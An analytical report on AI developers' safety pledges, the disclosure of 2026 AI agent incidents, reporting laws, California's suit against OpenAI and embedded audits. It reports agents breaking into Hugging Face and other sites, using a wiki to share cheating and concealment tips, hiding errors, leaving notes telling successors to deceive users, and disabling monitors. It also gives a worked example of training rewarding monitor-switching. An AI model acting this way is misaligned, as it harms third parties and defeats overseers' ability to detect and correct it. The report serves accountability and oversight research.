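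Other critics object to Anthropic's overall direction. In November 2026, shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced that the center had joined scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders in a statement against the company. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about it. They are accusing it of hypocrisy more than of breaking a commitment, since Anthropic had not promised to stay out of that race.

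OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its own safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system. The argument for such a clause is that strict safeguards on one model protect few people once criminals can use an equally capable model from another developer. But a single careless developer can then loosen the rules for everyone whose policy contains a similar clause. The institute's reviewers saw this conditional attitude in all the developers and thought it encouraged a race to the bottom. The clause is also hard to apply honestly, because OpenAI would presumably decide for itself whether a rival's release justified the change, and it can see little more of its rivals' safeguards than the public can.

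None of this amounts to breaking a commitment, which would mean acting against the terms in force. A company that announces new terms before acting on them has revised its commitment. The reviewers accuse Anthropic of retreating from its pledge, but they do not claim that it violated the pledge while it was in force. Open revision is better than secret breach because governments and rivals learn that they can no longer rely on the old terms and can adjust their plans.

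Even so, a right to revise can remove most of a promise's value. Suppose that breaking a pledge would do a company 10 units of harm through fines and lost trust, while revising it openly would do 3 units through bad publicity. The company will keep the pledge only as long as keeping it does less than 3 units of harm. This weakens conditional promises most, because they require nothing of the company until the danger arrives, which is when it has the strongest reason to rewrite them. A long notice period before any weaker terms took effect would help, since the company would have to decide before it knew exactly what it would gain.

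According to the institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has offered his support. Each would stop only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. None has defined what would start such a pause, what would end it or who would judge. Because the terms must be verifiable, these statements do not commit the companies to pausing until someone can check compliance across borders.

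Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to "pace the frontier". The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Anthropic, in the filing for its share sale, warned that this call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". The warning makes the difference between a public appeal and a commitment unusually clear. Companies word such filings carefully because investors can sue over misleading ones, so the filings might be a good place to start for anyone who wants to know what a developer has committed to.

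### What OpenAI's perplexity data lets outsiders check

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that shows how well each generation of its models predicts text before task-specific training. Developers normally keep such figures secret. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on this measure, and not cross them until they have better ways to understand and monitor their models.

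A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average penalty for its predictions:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of log(probability the model gave to each token that actually came next)

N is the number of tokens in the test text, which the model must not have seen in training. A perfect predictor would score 0, so lower is better. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, which began to solve open problems in mathematics, scored about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these models typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear at scores between 0.70 and 0.68, though he does not know which abilities.

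Outsiders cannot confirm any of these numbers. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that the test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Repeating the measurement would require both that text and the models in their unfinished form. The release still has some value. OpenAI accepted a real disadvantage by publishing the figures, which it admits give competitors a clearer view of where the company stands. It also put a series of figures on record, so outsiders would have reason to question a later figure that fits badly with the earlier ones.

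One other company, Microsoft, has used the same test. It had access to OpenAI's test text and divides text into tokens the same way. It reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison shows that two developers can use the same measure, but each measured its own model and published its own result, and nobody checked either one.

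For most other pairs of companies, the raw numbers would not be comparable. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well and each has a total penalty of 20. If one divides the passage into 25 tokens and the other into 20, the first scores 0.8 per token and the second 1.0. thezvi is concerned that OpenAI's own graph may not correct for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested measuring the penalty per byte of text instead, which would remove this problem but not the effect of differences in training data. OpenAI concedes in its post that skill at predicting code is a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they were trained on. A developer that wanted to stay within a limit could exploit this by training on less code, which would make its model look weaker than it was.

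More seriously, the measure covers only the first stage of training. Pachocki acknowledges that teaching a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. According to thezvi, the graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, although OpenAI's models improved enormously in between. A limit on perplexity alone would have registered hardly any of that progress. Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other measurements but has not specified which.

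The data show how strong OpenAI's models are, but reveal nothing about its safeguards or whether a training run stopped on a given day. Armstrong's and Emery-Xu's models of races suggest that, when a race is close, knowing a competitor's strength can make rivals more reckless as well as more trusting.

No other developer had agreed to the proposed limits when The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) covered the post. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, linked the idea to the clause of the White House accord under which companies agreed to develop common standards. Several commentators, including thezvi, called on Anthropic to publish its own figures. But thezvi also points out that Anthropic had just sold shares to the public and was in a legally sensitive quiet period until 14 December, and that publishing a new figure during that period might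 expose it to claims that it should have told investors earlier. Its silence until that date is therefore weak evidence of anything.

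## What governments learned of the 2026 AI agent incidents, and when

Researchers who score companies on their published documents have to take most of what they read on trust. The AI agent incidents of 2026 allow a better test. Agents from several developers accessed computers or websites without permission, mostly during training or testing. Victims or outside researchers noticed some of these incidents, so people outside the companies could compare what had happened with what the developer had disclosed, and when.

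### When each side found out

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When others learned | Who found or announced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI model uploads a file to a public site so that it can cite it | October 2025 | 25 May 2026 | 16 September 2026 | OpenAI |
| An OpenAI model uses an access key that someone had left exposed | By 25 May 2026 | 25 May | 16 September | OpenAI |
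| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic announced it |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | From May | Weeks before 4 September | 4 September | Outside researchers, though OpenAI already knew |
| OpenAI models hide mistakes during training | By 9 July | 9 July | 16 September | OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI's role became public on 21 July | Hugging Face |
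| Models act outside a UK government test | 25–28 July | 3 August (OpenAI) | UK AI Security Institute on 28 July; the public on 4 August | UK AI Security Institute |
| An OpenAI model attacks a real website during an outside firm's test | By 29 July | 29 July | 4 August | Irregular, the testing firm |
| An unreleased OpenAI model adds unauthorised instructions to its own notes | By 9 August | 9 August | 16 September | OpenAI |

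The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's technical report and Fortune's coverage of it, and the Anthropic dates come from Anadolu Agency. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists when OpenAI discovered several of the incidents it published in September.

Other incidents are harder to date. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported such behaviour months after it happened. OpenAI acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the software package repository RubyGems, only after third parties had made them public, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked foreign government databases containing sensitive health information.

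For most of these incidents, the table can show only when the public found out, and governments may have heard privately before then. LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards* reports that OpenAI said in September it was working with "dozens of government regulatory agencies worldwide", but OpenAI did not say what it had told them or when. In the British case, a government body was running the test, so it knew before the developer did.

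### Why disclosure came late

Developers disclosed some incidents late because they had not noticed them, others because they were still working out what had happened, and others because they had chosen not to tell anyone.

OpenAI did not notice the Hugging Face attack while it was under way. A week after the attack ended, it concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, but Hugging Face had already announced the breach by then. The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI had "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped the testing environment. Missing the signs would mean that its monitoring was poor, while ignoring them would mean that it knew enough to look further and perhaps to warn others.

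A file upload by an OpenAI model in October 2025 apparently went unnoticed for about seven months. OpenAI had asked the model to cite a source for its answer, and the model put a file on a public hosting service so that it had something to cite. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, date two such uploads to October and January. The October upload seems to be the one Financial Express lists as discovered on 25 May.

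Developers may also not know about an incident because the test is running on someone else's machines. On 28 July the UK AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during a hacking test that had begun three days earlier. According to OpenAI (2026), the institute contained the activity within about an hour but did not tell OpenAI until 3 August. OpenAI published an account the next day. The institute counted 19 events, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models. It had given the agents internet access without telling them explicitly how they could use it, and it accepts that this may have contributed to the events.

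In the test run by Irregular, a firm that examines models' hacking abilities, the models were supposed to have no internet access. A configuration error gave them access, and one model broke into a real website that happened to have the same address as the fictional target. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, and OpenAI made the incident public six days later.

An investigation could explain a gap of six days. OpenAI also moved quickly after connecting its agents to the Hugging Face attack, announcing the link the next day and publishing a technical report five weeks later. But after discovering the model's use of the exposed key, it took 114 days to disclose it. It took 69 days to disclose the hidden mistakes and 38 to disclose the unauthorised instructions. Financial Express reports that OpenAI had previously collected several examples of misbehaviour before publishing them together, so at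 least part of these longer delays probably came from how it publishes rather than from time spent investigating.

The German wiki incident is the clearest case of a company knowing about an incident and not disclosing it. According to the Reuters story in NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, OpenAI's agents began using the wiki, a site for programmers, as a message board in May, exchanging advice on cheating in tasks and hiding their behaviour. In late August, Sydney Von Arx of the safety nonprofit Nightingale and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents while searching the internet for such activity. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had already known for weeks.

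OpenAI later said that it had not disclosed the activity because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour that the company had reported before, according to CNA. In giving this reason, OpenAI conceded that it had chosen not to disclose the activity. Four people told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more closely at this pattern of activity but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation.

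Anthropic's case could fit any of the three explanations. On 30 July it disclosed breaches by its models dating back to April, but those dates do not show when it found out. The same is true of the incidents at Meta and Moonshot.

### OpenAI's framework for reporting incidents

OpenAI responded to the criticism on 16 September by publishing *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how it will track, investigate and disclose cases in which models behave in ways their makers did not intend. It published six incident reports at the same time.

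Any employee can flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment teams then review it and place it on one of three tracks, which Fried and Sabin describe:

- If the case is ready for disclosure, OpenAI will report it publicly within six business days.
- If it needs a minor investigation, OpenAI will report it within 12 business days.
- If it needs a larger investigation, disclosure will take longer. This track will generally be for complex cases that involve third parties.

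OpenAI may publish a first notice before it finishes investigating, but security, legal and other obligations can delay the details. Employees who think the company should disclose an incident can appeal to senior leaders if colleagues overrule them. The framework is voluntary. OpenAI says it favours transparency even when it is unsure how significant an incident is. It is working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

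If OpenAI had applied the 12-day limit from the day of discovery, it would have published the use of the exposed key by about 10 June instead of 16 September. The framework should therefore help when a company knows about an incident but is slow to disclose it. It cannot help while nobody at OpenAI has noticed the incident, as in the first week of the Hugging Face attack.

Third parties need to know most urgently, since they may have to secure their systems, but most of their cases will go on the track with no fixed time limit. There can be good reasons to delay telling the public, as with the Brotli flaw, but they rarely justify a delay in telling the victim or a government agency in confidence.

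Outsiders will also find the deadlines hard to check. They can see the date of a report, but they must rely on OpenAI for the date an employee first flagged the case, and they cannot see the cases the teams decided not to publish. To check the deadlines, someone would have to compare OpenAI's internal list of flagged cases with its public reports.

### What the law lets governments demand

Three laws set deadlines for reporting serious incidents, so governments do not have to rely only on voluntary reports. One of these laws was not yet in force when the 2026 incidents took place.

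| Law | Deadline for reporting | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days after the developer becomes aware, depending on the harm; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
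| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Whether an incident triggers a duty depends on how the law defines it. SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its fines apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law recognises four kinds:

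1. Somebody gains access to model weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves this term for dangers such as a cyberattack that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

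The Hugging Face attack involved a loss of control, but nobody has reported any deaths or injuries from it. The fourth definition might cover the attack, or the model that gave itself instructions to ignore its developers, but OpenAI could argue that neither showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack, the best-known AI incident of the year, may therefore have fallen outside California's reporting duty.

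SB 53 also requires large developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The public may never see these summaries. Developers can also be fined for breaking their own published safety frameworks, including promises that were once voluntary. They can still change a framework if they publish the change and a justification.

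The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader, and OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice that sets the deadlines. But the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Many of the 2026 incidents involved unreleased models, so a developer could argue that the exemption covers them.

The European Commission has stronger powers to obtain information than California does. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine a developer that ignores a formal request for information or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. If a company gives too little detail in response to an investigative subpoena, California's attorney general has to ask a court to compel a better answer.

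All the reporting deadlines in the table start when the developer learns of the incident. This is fair, since developers cannot report incidents they do not know about, but it also means that a developer with poor monitoring has less to report. Unless the law also requires good monitoring, a strict reporting duty gives companies a slight incentive not to look for incidents.

Audits can reduce this problem because auditors need not wait for the company to notice something. Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. In California, the 2025 version of SB 813 proposed letting private bodies recognised by the state certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits. The 2025 version of AB 1405, also in California, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and let people report auditors' misconduct. Members of Congress have also proposed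 independent security audits for the developers of the most powerful models, according to Reuters.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California already had an assurance about safety from OpenAI. In October 2025 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, finished reviewing the company's restructuring plan. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) says he secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized", but that wording is too vague for anyone to check.

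California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served a subpoena at the end of the month (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Other states also sought information from OpenAI, in a coalition that believed the company had "released" an experimental model without adequate safeguards (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). OpenAI described a different kind of failure, in which the agents escaped from an internal test.

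On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. Reuters describes this as the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks. It relies on two general laws:

- **Unfair competition.** California prohibits unfair, unlawful and deceptive business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls and constant oversight during testing, while it broke its own internal policies and pressed on despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. Civil penalties can reach $2,500 per violation, so the total depends heavily on how a court counts violations.
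- **Public nuisance.** Bonta alleges that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone whose computers are connected to the internet, and that the company should bear the cost of preventing harm.

California wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it develops and tests models, pay penalties, and give up any profits from the practices the state is suing over, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

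Bonta writes in the complaint that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". Reuters has since quoted Bonta as calling the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents", and The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes his office as referring to "at least 80 cyber incidents". These descriptions of the figure differ in meaning, since an agent that uploads a file without permission might count as a loss of control even if it attacked no one. Without OpenAI's definition and its list of cases, the number is little help in judging how serious the incidents were.

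The state says it has tried to get those details. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It allegedly refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* also reports that the attorney general complained that OpenAI had not answered his office's "detailed questions".

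OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has found. He said the company had worked extensively and transparently to understand the incidents, published technical and independent reports, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. He added that it would keep engaging constructively with the attorney general's office.

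The complaint is one side's account, and no court has tested its allegations. Companies often resist broad subpoenas for ordinary legal reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or privileged advice. Bonta described the case again in his newsletter at the end of that week, but *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, The News International's article on the newsletter, reported no further filing.

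If the case proceeds, the state can demand internal records and question employees under oath. A court could then compare what OpenAI told the public with what it knew, which would be a slow form of verification. A victory for California would also make it riskier for developers to exaggerate their safeguards. But it might encourage them to say less about those safeguards, since a company that claims nothing about its oversight is harder to accuse of deception.

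### Why the known cases give no rate

Developers have not promptly reported every incident they knew about. In the German wiki case, OpenAI knew about the activity, but the public learned of it from other people. OpenAI described its six September reports as an initial set rather than a comprehensive account, and warned readers not to infer from them how often its models misbehave.

The number of incidents that remain hidden is hard to estimate. Outsiders tend to find those that leave traces on public websites or harm someone who complains, so incidents confined to a developer's own systems are probably underrepresented. The developer may miss some as well. METR testified to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on instructions telling the models how to behave (Johnson 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking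 spree*). A developer cannot be sure its own list of incidents is complete if its agents can suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to do both, according to the Associated Press.

Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch and mark some, release them, and later see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method could give a regulator a rough estimate of the total number of incidents:

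total incidents ≈ (number on the company's list × number that outsiders found) ÷ number on both lists

Suppose the company has a list of 80 incidents and outside researchers independently find 12 (the 12 is invented for illustration). If six of the 12 are on the company's list, the estimated total is 160 incidents, and if three are, it is 320. The method assumes that each search is equally likely to find any incident and that neither search influences the other. In practice, a conspicuous attack is likely to be on both lists, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

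Even this rough calculation requires the company's full list, so the 80 case files would be much more useful to California than a count of 80. Calculating a rate would also require the number of test and training runs in which an incident could have happened, because 80 losses of control in a thousand runs would suggest something very different from 80 in ten million.

Comparing companies by their incident counts can also be misleading, because a frank developer may look worse than a secretive one, as could happen in the Future of Life Institute's grades. OpenAI's complaint that California has singled it out is partly fair, because some of the evidence against it came from its own disclosures. To compare developers, a regulator would need them to use the same definition of an incident, search their logs equally thoroughly and report how many runs they had searched.

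## What outside auditors inside AI companies can and cannot establish

California's lawyers subpoenaed OpenAI for its incident records and, by their account, received little. An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to non-public systems and records, and who could in principle read incident records without a subpoena. In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to allow embedded evaluators into their companies.

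Until then, outsiders had mostly tested models shortly before release. OpenAI began supporting independent tests of early versions before deployment with GPT-4, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for covert misbehaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. It points out that the Hugging Face attack arose well before outsiders would have seen a finished model. A model can do harm inside the company long before its release, and much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model alone does not assess.

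### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues published the most detailed plan for such audits in January 2026. Auditors would check a developer's safety and security claims against non-public information and examine the whole company, including its chips, its decision-making and the models it uses only internally. This broad scope is meant to prevent *abstraction errors*, in which an auditor treats a part as if it stood for the whole. For example, an auditor might correctly approve one model while staff were using a less guarded version that the auditor never saw.

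Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust.

| Level | Length | What auditors can see | What they still assume | What may escape them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, its written reasoning and a few internal documents | That most of what the company tells them is true | Any deliberate concealment |
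| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals; samples of training logs; records of compute use, decisions and past incidents; staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them | Long-running concealment and undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, safety-related internal messages and all relevant staff | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
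| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, the hardware and short-notice inspections | Very little | Evasion methods that no expert has thought of |

The first two levels can expose mistakes but are poor at exposing fraud. At AAL-1, auditors can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use, which can catch carelessness and cherry-picked results. But auditors at either level could not have established for a government whether OpenAI had stopped training in September, because a company willing to lie could have left the training run out of the records it handed over.

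At AAL-3, auditors could report that they had accounted for the company's computing and found no undisclosed run above an agreed size. A very sceptical government might still not rely on this if the stakes were high enough. Brundage and colleagues call AAL-4 "treaty-grade" because it is meant to satisfy rival states that expect each other to cheat. At that level, auditors should detect even fairly small hidden runs.

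They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January they thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

Some obstacles are technical. AAL-3 requires a reliable account of how a company used all of its computing power, which is hard to produce. It also requires cryptographic records that link each model to the training that produced it. AAL-4 also requires chips that can prove what code they are running, and experts who take apart samples of the hardware to check for tampering. Companies need ways to show auditors secret information without leaking it, and the protected test environments that Brundage and colleagues mention had worked only on small systems.

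Other obstacles are institutional. AAL-3 requires several accredited audit teams that take no money from the company, and a body that oversees them and reads their unredacted reports. There is also no agreement on how much a model must change before an old audit stops applying to it, although an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

Cost seems a smaller problem. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million a year. According to estimates collected by Fortune, OpenAI spent a comparable sum on computing just to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

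Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would do some of the auditing they recommend. This gives them an interest in concluding that the industry needs more auditors, though it doesn't make their account of the levels wrong.

### From the pledges to the contracts

In his essay of 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that all frontier developers give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*). The evaluators would check that companies were keeping their safety commitments, report incidents and assess whether models behaved as intended. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. (He is the blogger thezvi.)

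Neither man defined "employee-like". An ordinary reader would probably take it to mean that evaluators could search the company's code, follow its internal discussions and ask questions of whoever could answer them. METR similarly wrote in October that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR and Transluce, which assess AI models, and with Goodfire, which specialises in *interpretability*, the study of how models work internally. The table draws on announcements by Apollo Research (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026) and Transluce (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*), the passages of OpenAI's post that Mowshowitz quotes, and press reports, including UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers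 to assess AI safety* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find out whether models try to undermine controls | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Judge OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitor and debug training runs |
| Duration | Four months | Not reported | Six weeks from early December | Not reported |
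| Staff | Six | Not reported | On-site team, size not reported | On-site team, size not reported |
| Materials | Relevant code, data and training records; intermediate versions of models | Intermediate versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; selected tests; many transcripts; safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
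| Payment | Not reported | Takes no money from AI companies | None, but OpenAI provides computing, devices and workspace | Not reported |
| Staff approval | OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview; Apollo can suggest names | Not reported | OpenAI approves Transluce's team and the researchers it may consult | Not reported |
| Redaction | OpenAI can remove confidential evidence, but not just because it is unfavourable | OpenAI can remove confidential information | OpenAI can request removal of trade secrets and other non-public information | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
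| Publication | Two reports | Findings, after redaction | One report, on released models only | Some findings; written mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce states that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access", so the contracts fall short of Altman's pledge for now. OpenAI instead linked the pilots to the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has plausibly met the accord's terms, but notes that its post did not mention Altman's promise. He also thinks people should welcome the pilots, since nobody forced OpenAI to run them and it chose credible partners.

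The four agreements differ widely. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within the one training run. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI called the scope "less expansive" than METR had proposed. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's systems for detecting misbehaviour, was still under discussion when Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) covered the plans. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

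Transluce's restriction on publishing may matter more than its short stay. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about that model. Many of the 2026 incidents involved unreleased models, so the public will learn nothing from Transluce about that kind of model. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That gives the company's overseers better information, but no government is listed as a recipient.

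Transluce's pilot is roughly as long as an AAL-1 audit, although it includes internal transcripts that such an audit might not. Apollo and METR will see the kind of training records AAL-2 requires. But an AAL-2 audit would also cover how the company divides its computing power and makes decisions, and would include interviews with staff in its security, policy and product departments. None of the pilots is close to AAL-3, which allows auditors to investigate anything that concerns them. An evaluator confined to one run, or to one kind of misbehaviour, could not confirm that OpenAI had paused its training elsewhere.

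### Anthropic, Accenture and who pays

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises access "comparable to an employee's", including the chance to watch models during training, follow decisions about them and speak directly to staff. This wording is much closer to the September pledges than OpenAI's contracts are, but those contracts are final, while Anthropic said it was still working out many of the details.

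Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. That averages at least $200 million a year from each. Brundage and colleagues expect even an AAL-4 audit to cost only a few million dollars, though the investment will presumably pay for much more than one audit. Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly. It says that in the long term the money "should come from pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

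Accenture and Anthropic had already announced a joint group in December 2025 to help Accenture's clients adopt Claude, so Accenture has a commercial interest in the reputation of the models it will evaluate. On the day of the new announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter calling for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". One of their minimum conditions was that an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the developers. Accenture would probably not meet that condition, unless its work with Claude is too small to count as significant for a company of its size.

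Accenture's size also makes it less likely to depend financially on Anthropic. In other industries, an auditor's independence usually comes into question when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. Anthropic is unlikely to provide that large a share of Accenture's fees, whereas a small specialist firm might depend on a single AI developer for most of its income. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal is not exclusive. Anthropic plans to admit other evaluators, and Accenture plans to work for other developers.

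Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's pay should never depend on its findings. They do not think this is enough, because when the company chooses the auditor, as the factories did in Gujarat, the auditor may still hope for more work or continued access. They wanted the AI industry to make progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors. They also want auditors to keep consulting separate from auditing and to wait before moving between audit firms and the companies they audit.

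By this standard Goodfire is hardly an auditor, because it will mainly help OpenAI improve its models. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work, and he mentions a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion. According to that report, Goodfire turned the idea down, which suggests it values its independence. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but readers have less reason to treat it as a check on the company.

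Auditors who take no money from AI companies can still face doubts about their independence. METR accepts none from AI companies or their executives, and Anthropic is discussing an arrangement in which METR would use its own funds. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Some such ties are hard to avoid, since few people have the necessary expertise and many of them own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

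### Did training reward subversion?

Apollo's pilot shows most clearly what embedded evaluators might establish. Apollo will investigate *subversion*, which it defines as a model's attempt to undermine the mechanisms that align or control it or its successors. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make confidently if it is to continue safely:

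1. Training did not incentivise subversion.
2. Demanding tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it while in use inside the company.
4. Somebody would detect the reasoning behind it.

Outsiders already have a reason to examine the first claim closely, because OpenAI disclosed that during training GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions advising future versions of itself to hide errors and misbehaviour from users. The disclosure shows that the behaviour occurred in training, but not that the training rewarded it.

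Whether training teaches a model to switch off its monitor depends on how its attempts are scored. Many reinforcement learning methods have a model attempt the same task several times, then make the attempts that scored above average more likely. In an invented example, a model makes eight attempts at a difficult programming task. In six, it leaves its monitor running, fails and scores 0. In the other two, it switches off the monitor, takes a forbidden shortcut and scores 1. The average is 0.25, so training makes the model more likely to switch off the monitor next time. If the grading system had detected the shortcut and scored those two attempts 0, all eight would have had the same score, and training would not have favoured switching off the monitor.

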